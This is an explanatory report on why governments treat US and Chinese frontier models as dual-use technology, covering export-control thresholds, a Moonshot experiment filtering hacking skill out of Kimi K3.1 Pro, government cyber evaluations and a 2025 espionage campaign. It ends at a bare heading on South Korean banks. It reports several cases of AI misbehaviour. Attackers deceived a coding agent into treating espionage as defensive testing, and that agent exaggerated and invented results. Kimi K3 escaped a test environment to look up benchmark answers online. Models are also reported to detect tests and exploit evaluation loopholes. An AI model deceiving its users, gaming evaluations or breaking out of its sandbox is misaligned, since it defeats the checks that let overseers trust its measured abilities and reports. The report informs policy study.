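# Lab security and the US-China split in AI: why governments treat frontier models as dual-use technology

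## What the two AI industries build and how governments became involved

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use them to write software, summarise documents, work on scientific problems and operate computers. Armies, intelligence services and criminals can use the same abilities, so governments have come to treat these models as *dual-use* technology, the export-control term for anything with both civilian and military or security uses. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China. Together they hold roughly nine-tenths of the computing capacity behind such models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The question of how well AI companies guard their models against theft now overlaps with the question of how much AI technology may pass between the two countries, though the two once had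 little to do with each other.

### Making a frontier model

Training a general-purpose AI model produces a large file of numbers. The model is a neural network, made of layers of small computing units that pass numbers to the next layer. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a *weight*, and the file contains these weights. During training, the network predicts something, such as the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. After many such steps, the weights encode what the model can do.

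Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the work into stages in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that drew on experts from more than thirty countries and international bodies. Developers first collect text, images and code from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter harmful material. Pre-training, the expensive stage, comes next. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Some companies own these chips and others rent them from a cloud provider. Pre-training produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not well suited to following instructions.

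Post-training makes a pre-trained model useful. Developers show the model worked examples of the behaviour they want, and they apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes comes from people's ratings, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer instead. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models larger. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that for its newest model, M4, it used a fifth as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. It also trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them. Reinforcement learning and evaluation together take up 30 to 40 per cent of the computing in MiniMax's research and development.

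Before release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search, filters that block harmful requests, and tools that let it plan and act. ChatGPT is such a system, and GPT is the family of models inside it. The system still needs chips after release because every answer takes computation. Engineers call this stage *inference*, and it has come to require more computation as "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before answering.

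Most of the newest models save computation by using only a small share of their weights (also called parameters) for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights but activates 66 billion of them, about 2.4 per cent, per token. The total number of weights determines how much storage and memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines how much arithmetic goes into an answer.

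### Why the weights cost so much and copy so easily

Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the data, staff and computing power needed to develop a leading AI system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Developers also pay for failed experiments and for the engineers who learn from them.

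None of this spending recurs when somebody copies the result. At one byte per weight, a common storage format, M4 fills 2.74 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive of the kind that shops sell. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second would move it in about 37 minutes. Step 5 Preview, a model with 600 billion weights from the Shanghai developer StepFun, would take eight. (Other formats change these figures by a factor of two or so, which hardly matters here.)

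A copy of the weights still needs hardware to run on. Serving thousands of customers takes a data centre, but a single user needs much less. Meta (2026), in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, advertises a model with 816 billion weights for use on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids the data collection, the failed runs and the training bill, and pays only the running costs. They do not get the knowledge of how to train the next model, or *algorithmic insights*. That knowledge is in code, documents and people's heads, and a developer has to protect it separately.

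### Two ways of serving a model

The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights on its own computers, or on those of a licensed cloud company, and sells access. The customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and those computers run the model and return an answer. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, raise the price, cut off a customer or replace the model.

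It is ordinary business for an AI company to replace the model its customers use. When DeepSeek (2026) launched its V4.1-Flash model on 10 September, it announced that from 14 September every API request for the older V4-Pro would go to the new model, even if customers changed nothing.

The alternative is to publish the weights, producing an *open-weight* model that anyone may download, run and modify. The same company often does both. DeepSeek published its V4 preview in April (DeepSeek, 2026), and anyone who downloaded the weights could keep running them whatever happened to the API. V4.1-Flash can be downloaded too, under a permissive licence that allows commercial use, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). DeepSeek still earns money from people who would rather not run half a trillion weights themselves, charging 60 cents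 per million output tokens off-peak.

"Open weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though the press and the companies often mix the two. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can study or repeat the work, as with the OLMo models from the American institute Ai2. Such releases are rare among the best-known models. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A person who downloads an open-weight model can run and alter it, but usually cannot see what went into it.

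For a government, the practical difference between closed and open-weight models is whether anyone can withdraw them after release. When an American export directive covered two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company was able to switch them off worldwide. No company can do this once other people have downloaded the weights.

### The companies

Five American developers come up repeatedly below. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI's flagship model is GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's is Gemini 4. xAI, now the AI division of the rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. These four sell access to their leading models and keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis and reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on 3 December 2026.

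Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a longer history of publishing weights. On 12 October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a set of models for running personal and professional agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*). Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it described as the most capable American open-weight model. According to Raschka's comparison, the most capable is now Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December.

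Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek is the best known abroad. Its main model for now is V4.1-Flash, although the company calls it the smallest of a new family and has promised a larger V4.1-Pro. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen and built its reputation on open weights. By January 2026 developers had downloaded Qwen models around 700 million times, more than any other open-weight family, according to figures in DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). But Alibaba withheld the weights of its current flagship, Qwen4-Max, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026).

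Moonshot, in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download on 4 November. It is the strongest open-weight model from any country in Raschka's comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before Raschka wrote, so the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best closed ones. This estimate covers only publicly available models, and laboratories may have had stronger ones in private for some time.

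Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM series. It released GLM-5.4 on 23 November through its subscription service for programmers, before publishing the model's size or test results (TechNode, 2026, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*). MiniMax followed in early December with M4, which TechNode (2026) calls the company's flagship in *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support*. MiniMax designed M4 to run on several makes of chip, including Huawei's, and says the shortage of fast memory in China is a main constraint on its research.

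StepFun is the smallest company on the list. It announced its preview model in September, in *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026), and promised to release the weights on 15 October. The finished Step 5 came out on 1 December. Artificial Analysis gave the preview 44 points on its Intelligence Index. It gave the finished model 40, according to *阶跃Step 5正式发布！万亿参数以下综合智能全球第一* (Yicai, 2026). The lower score probably reflects a change in the test. Artificial Analysis revises the index between versions, so Raschka used a different one to compare models over time. Scores in company announcements need the same caution because companies choose which tests to show.

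### The government bodies

The US government first became involved in AI through chips and turned to models later. By mid-2025, both the US and China had made AI part of their national strategies. The Trump administration's action plan declared a "race to achieve global dominance" and proposed exporting American chips, models and standards together to friendly countries. China's plan, from around the same time, called for a "diverse, open, and innovative" AI ecosystem and more international dialogue. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, told DW that China was not seeking dominance but would take the lead where the United States had withdrawn.

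Neither country has a single ministry for AI. Bodies that already had broader responsibilities do the work, and the pairs below are only rough equivalents.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes export rules and decides on licences. | The Ministry of Commerce administers China's own export controls. |
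| Foreign intelligence | The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. | The Ministry of State Security gathers intelligence abroad and pursues foreign spies at home. |
| Civilian network security | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps federal agencies and infrastructure operators defend their systems. | The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates data, online content and public AI services. |
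| Criminal investigation | The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage, theft of trade secrets and computer crime. | The Ministry of Public Security, the national police authority, investigates computer crime. |
| Model testing and safety research | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models and develops standards. | The China AI Safety and Development Association links research institutions that work on AI safety. |

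CAISI tests foreign models as well as American ones. In July 2026, it and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a week after the model came out. China also has a body with no close American counterpart, the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans economic policy and helps screen foreign investment for security risks.

### Chronology

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
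- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the "Diffusion Rule", which extended export controls to the weights of the most capable closed models and which the Trump administration moved to rescind that May.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model.
- November 2025: Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it linked to China, had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations.
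- December 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to vetted Chinese buyers, in exchange for a cut of the proceeds.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before it gave any foreign person access to its two most advanced models.
- September 2026: US agencies published an advisory on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.
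- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

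## What makes a general-purpose AI model a dual-use technology

In export control, *dual-use* has a narrower meaning than in most discussion of AI. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, define a dual-use item as one with civil uses as well as uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. That definition alone covers lorries, boots and spreadsheets, so governments rely on lists of controlled items. The most influential list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China. Its members list a civilian item if it is a major or key element in building, using or improving military capabilities. They also consider whether non-members can supply the same thing, whether export controls on it would work, and whether they can specify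 it clearly and objectively.

A frontier model plausibly meets the main test, but the other three are harder to meet. Open-weight models pose a particular difficulty because the Wassenaar list and the EAR generally exempt software and technology that are already freely available.

Weapons are on a separate list because they are designed for military use, and exporting one generally requires a licence whoever the buyer is. Whether a dual-use good needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the purpose. An American firm can usually ship a precision machine tool to Germany without a licence, but not to an Iranian missile factory.

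"Dual-use" also means more than "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for a technology, such as electricity, that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to inventions in other fields. AI fits that description too. Armies depend on electricity, but no government puts it on a control list, because every country can generate it. Governments instead control particular devices that run on electricity, such as the fast switches that fire nuclear detonators. Calling a model dual-use in the export-control sense means that, like those switches, it could be withheld from an adversary, who would be worse off without it.

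Biologists use a related phrase, *dual-use research of concern*, for legitimate research whose results or methods someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. In 2011, two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, and a US advisory board at first asked them to leave the methods out of their papers. This kind of policy aims to prevent misuse by anyone, including a lone amateur, and its controls fall on funders, universities and journals instead of exporters. AI policy has borrowed from both biosecurity and export control. Some officials fear that a chatbot could coach an amateur in making a pathogen, as a biosafety committee might, while others demand a licence before a foreigner may use a model, as an export-control office would.

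The export-control tradition currently prevails in Washington. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to select some frontier models for early government review. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) compares this treatment to that of the sensors, lasers and avionics on the Wassenaar list. But the models fit export law less well than this comparison suggests. Export law covers commodities, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The Commerce Department did not identify any such item when it imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models in June 2026, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

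### Four cases

Banks and armies use the same algorithms to encrypt messages. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies that wanted to sell abroad shipped a weakened version with 40-bit keys, which an eavesdropper could break by trying about a trillion possibilities. But Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had been circulating abroad since 1991, and in 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book. The government moved encryption to the dual-use list in 1996 and relaxed most of the controls in 2000. The weakened "export-grade" modes remained in web software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force secure connections to fall back on them. Encryption met the definition of dual-use, but the controls failed because the software could be copied for free and foreigners could write their own.

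Unlike an AI model, uranium can't be copied, and an inspector can measure how enriched it is. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, most power reactors burn fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapon designers want about 90. Civilian and military uses still overlap, because a plant that enriches uranium to reactor grade has already done well over half of the work of reaching weapons grade.

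The same commercial satellite image can show a farmer which fields are dry and an artillery officer where the guns are. Governments therefore control how sharp an image a company may sell, of which place, how soon and to whom. In March 2025 the US government temporarily suspended Ukrainian accounts on its portal for commercial images. A closed AI model resembles this case more than the other two, because the provider can cut off a customer but cannot take back what it has already delivered.

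Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to find the memory error in a piece of software and write an input that triggers it. The software's maintainer needs this input to confirm a repair, and an intruder needs it to break in. Both send the same request and differ only in whether they have permission to attack the target, which the assistant usually cannot check. But an assistant that fails at such tasks is not a key element of anyone's military capability. Whether a coding assistant is dual-use in the export-control sense therefore depends on how good it is, and a government that wants to control only the good ones has to set a threshold for capability.

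### Thresholds of computation and of ability

President Biden drew one in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. It introduced the term *dual-use foundation model* for a model that meets all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of weights.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
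- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

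The administration had no way to measure "serious risk", so it based the reporting requirement on the amount of computation used to train a model. Until the Commerce Department worked out better technical conditions, developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication). The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reports had to cover the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

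One great advantage of this kind of threshold is that a developer can calculate in advance whether a model will cross it. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip when the order came out, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If training runs at 40 per cent of that speed, 30,000 chips need a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make the same calculation.

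A computation threshold is a poor guide to whether a model has the particular ability that worries a government. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active weight per token. MiniMax's M4 has 66 billion active weights, and its reinforcement learning used a fifth as much computation as its pre-training, so MiniMax would have had to pre-train it on about 210 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. M4 therefore very probably falls below the threshold, regardless of what it can do.

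Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in a British test of cyber ability, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same model with much more post-training, and it more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's own hacking test. A threshold that counted only pre-training would not have distinguished between the two models.

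Governments can instead measure the dangerous ability directly, as Executive Order 14409 does with a classified benchmark of cyber capability. But nobody can test a model until a developer has trained it, and by then there are weights to steal. The result can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Such cheating inflates a score, but a model that recognises a test could also lower its score. A developer without access to a classified benchmark also cannot tell beforehand how its model will score, so the benchmark falls short of the clear and objective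 specification that Wassenaar members look for.

The two measures probably work best in sequence. An agency would use computation to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide which rules apply. Biden's order worked roughly this way. A small model that was unusually good at hacking would still go untested.

### The argument in five premises

Where exactly to draw the line matters only if there is a good reason to control the models above it. Written out, the usual reasoning has five premises:

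1. Frontier models give their users significant offensive capability.
2. The same weights serve civil and hostile uses.
3. Nobody can cleanly separate the two uses.
4. Developers and governments can restrict access.
5. Restriction gains more than it costs.

The conclusion that governments should treat frontier models as a security matter depends on all five, or at least on versions of them strong enough to support it. Encryption is a cautionary example because it satisfied the first three but failed the fourth.

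Success in tests of offensive cyber capability may not carry over to well-defended targets, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks with no human defenders. Skilled attackers also had good tools long before AI. The best reason for concern despite these limits is that AI can reduce the money and labour an attack requires. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), and at that price a state or a gang can attempt a great many. Newer models also rely less on weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into a more secure network with no deliberately planted way in, and did so in every completed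 run. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a reason for caution but does not show that the models provide such help.

Few people dispute that the same model weights can serve both peaceful and hostile uses. Critics object that the same is true of kitchen knives and search engines. They argue that harm comes from a complete system, with tools, instructions and a target, so the law should regulate the system and the person who runs it. They are partly right, since a chat service with filters is a different product from the bare weights inside it. But someone who has the weights can build the hostile system with little extra work, and someone who lacks them mostly cannot. Serving both uses is also not enough to make something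 a dual-use technology. It must give a state a significant new capability, which knives do not.

The third premise is the one that an experiment can test, and Moonshot has run something close to the right experiment.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the skill to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Moonshot removed both from the version meant for release and kept the ordinary coding tasks (Maier, 2026). Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid releasing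 open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot then compared the versions on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual protections switched on. A version trained without the cuts passed 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. The released version passed 81 per cent, and the older K3 passed 33.3 per cent.

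The new training raised the score by about 57 points, and the filtering removed 9.5 of them, or one sixth. That fraction probably understates the filtering's effect a little, because scores bunch up near the top of any scale. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Some hacking skill can therefore be removed without ruining a model's other abilities. The released model remained excellent at programming, scoring 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

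Most of it stayed in, for which there are two possible explanations. The first is that exploiting a flaw may be largely ordinary programming, which involves reading unfamiliar code, guessing how it behaves, running it, and trying again. If so, no filter will do much better unless it also makes the model a worse programmer. The second is that Moonshot's filter may have been incomplete. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. To find out, somebody would have to filter the data from the beginning, pay for a second pre-training run, and report how both versions do at ordinary coding.

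Outside testing suggests that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro retains considerable ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI ran it on three new cyber ranges and found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Martin reports that on the easiest range, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference too small to mean anything. Neither completed the hardest range. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need to modify or trick it.

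Moonshot judges a release against models that are already public, and it never promised a harmless one. It reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, scores 85.7 per cent on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have scored nearly five points higher without the filtering, and scored almost five points lower with it. This rule is reasonable for a single release but gives little protection across the industry, because the permitted level rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger model.

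Even a perfect filter could only remove hacking skills from a model, and defenders need those skills too. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody has looked at for years. A perfect filter would also remove this use. China's draft export controls of October 2026, as Baptista describes them, would ban the export of AI technology for generating or mutating malware but only restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. That distinction is sensible for specialised products, since few civilians need malware and many need to find bugs, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the same weights can do both.

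The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot shipped it. Anybody with the weights and some computing power can train the missing material back in, which is evidently why Biden's order included models that somebody could "easily" modify. On the present evidence the third premise holds, though it depends heavily on the word "cleanly", because developers can lower the hostile ability somewhat, with modest side effects, until someone decides to restore it.

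### How long a restriction lasts

Developers can restrict access to a closed model, at least crudely. In June, Anthropic switched off its two models for everyone because, according to Mayer Brown, it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

The serious objection is that other developers catch up. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in offensive cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has roughly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Both estimates are longer than the roughly three-month gap between open and closed models on general tests, which fits the uneven profile of Kimi K3, but they are still short. Britain's National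 Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities of today's closed frontier models to appear in open-weight models in 2027. On the Wassenaar members' question about outside supply, these estimates mean that an outside supplier of frontier models will exist within the year.

AISI replies that the gap "gives advance notice". Half a year is enough for software maintainers to find and fix many flaws if they get the strong model first. The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A developer can keep a particular model from hostile actors for as long as it keeps the weights secure, but those actors can get the same ability once somebody publishes an equally good model.

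The fifth premise therefore matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. If nobody can separate attack from defence, each month of restriction also keeps the model from hospitals, software maintainers and allied governments that would have used it to protect themselves. Restriction provides a delay of several months, and the value of that delay depends on how much these defenders repair in that time and who has access to the model while they do it.

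## What frontier models have done in cyber operations

Until 2025, hackers mostly used language models as assistants. In the cases that Woodward and Rogoyski review, hackers used models to improve phishing messages, write malware faster, translate text and research targets, but broke in themselves. In 2025, an espionage group used a model to carry out most of a break-in.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

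Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign in September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group built a control program around Anthropic's coding agent and deceived the model into treating the work as defensive security testing. The campaign targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

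According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It surveyed networks, broke into them, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and wrote up its own activity. People stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

If people do between a tenth and a fifth of the work, the same team can cover five to ten times as many targets. But this calculation overstates the model's contribution, because the model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its output by hand. They also probably kept the hard decisions for themselves. The coordination and volume of the operation were new, but independent analysts noted that its tools were unsophisticated and largely open source.

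Nearly everything the public knows about this case comes from Anthropic, which could observe it unusually well because it was serving the model. No company can observe an open-weight model that way when it runs on an attacker's own machines, so lists of known cases will tend to over-represent closed models.

### Simulated attacks and Claude Mythos Preview

One campaign gives little idea of a trend, because outsiders don't know how good the victims' defences were and nobody can run it again. Testers therefore run successive models on the same simulated network. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise results from such tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The number of completed steps rose nearly sixfold,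 doubling about every seven months, although growth from near zero always looks steep. A full attempt cost about £65.

No public model finished the attack. The models did badly in phases where they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code), and when they had to manage several processes at once. The NCSC also found their activity fairly easy to detect.

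Within weeks, a restricted model had finished an attack of this sort. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up over previous frontier models. AISI tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32-step attack line*, a blog post for software developers, reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, so the ability was evidently not unique to one company's training methods.

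Anthropic worried in particular that Mythos Preview could develop *exploits*, which are working attacks that use a flaw, or *vulnerability*, in software. Most flaws never become exploits, because modern software has several layers of protection and an attacker must defeat each of them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete one. This was a main reason Anthropic held back a general release and shared the model with selected partners through Project Glasswing.

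Scores for just finding flaws rose less, which fits this account. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real software, compared with 66.6 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate halved, but Opus 4.6 was already good at the task.

Anthropic also ran the model on software that people use every day. daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's announcement, lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. A third flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, had let any outsider take full control of certain servers for 17 years. These discoveries partly answer the complaint that benchmarks are artificial, since the flaws were in real software and human experts had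 missed them for at least 16 years. They do not show that the model could get past a security team, because it had time to study the code and nobody was trying to stop it. Even so, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, this kind of capability reportedly led Washington to restrict two later Anthropic models in June.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the open-weight model most likely to rival Mythos Preview, a few days before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

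Each of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model a recent flaw in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model earns partial credit for each milestone, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to making the program run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

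All of Kimi K3's points came from the lower rungs. It achieved full code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. (A result of none out of 41 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent.)

The institutes' other test used the 32-step corporate network, which has about twenty machines and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours to get through.

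| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks, of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |

Each model had only ten attempts, so the average step is the more reliable column. One success in ten could reflect a true success rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

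Kimi K3 never completed a browser exploit on ExploitBench, failing 41 times, but it did take over a simulated company once. The company was weakly defended, the model started with access to its network, and the testers had built a route through the network. An intruder in that position can get a long way without the skills that ExploitBench measures. For an ordinary business, the takeover is probably more worrying than the browser failures are reassuring.

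The simulated network also had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended organisations once someone has given it access and told it to. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to some of their usual tests, so the model's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench.

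The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on for customers, to measure the most the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting anything the testers asked. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, and the practical gap for a criminal choosing a tool that July would have been smaller, because the better models were more likely to refuse. The gap in ability did not last long. Kimi K3's successor was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, even after Moonshot's filtering.

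Zhipu, by contrast, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August, it then delayed the release of the weights because of the risk and gave selected security partners access first.

In the company's test results, which Baptista and Chen reported, GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as the best American model, Mythos 5, but was much worse at exploiting them. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, against 83.8 for Mythos 5, and 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours raised GLM-5.3's total by about a quarter and Mythos 5's by more than a third.

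Zhipu's ExploitBench figures are probably close to what the government testers would have obtained. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the company followed the benchmark's official settings. It reports a score of 78.0 for Mythos 5, near the 76.2 that the institutes measured for the leading American models. If the two sets of scores are comparable, Zhipu's result more than doubled between GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

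By September the weights were public, and American officials heard a stronger claim about them. According to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an American frontier developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That model was almost certainly GLM-5.3. The committees add that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then.

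The committees' foreword does not name the developer or give its scores, so the claim can only be checked against other results. It fits them fairly well. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Mythos Preview did in April, although GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5, a newer model.

The committees conclude that Washington can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But the gap from April to September is five months, within the four to seven that AISI estimated for open-weight models in July, so the finding mostly confirms what was known. The committees also estimate that stripping the safeguards from the published weights would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

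### The South Korean banks

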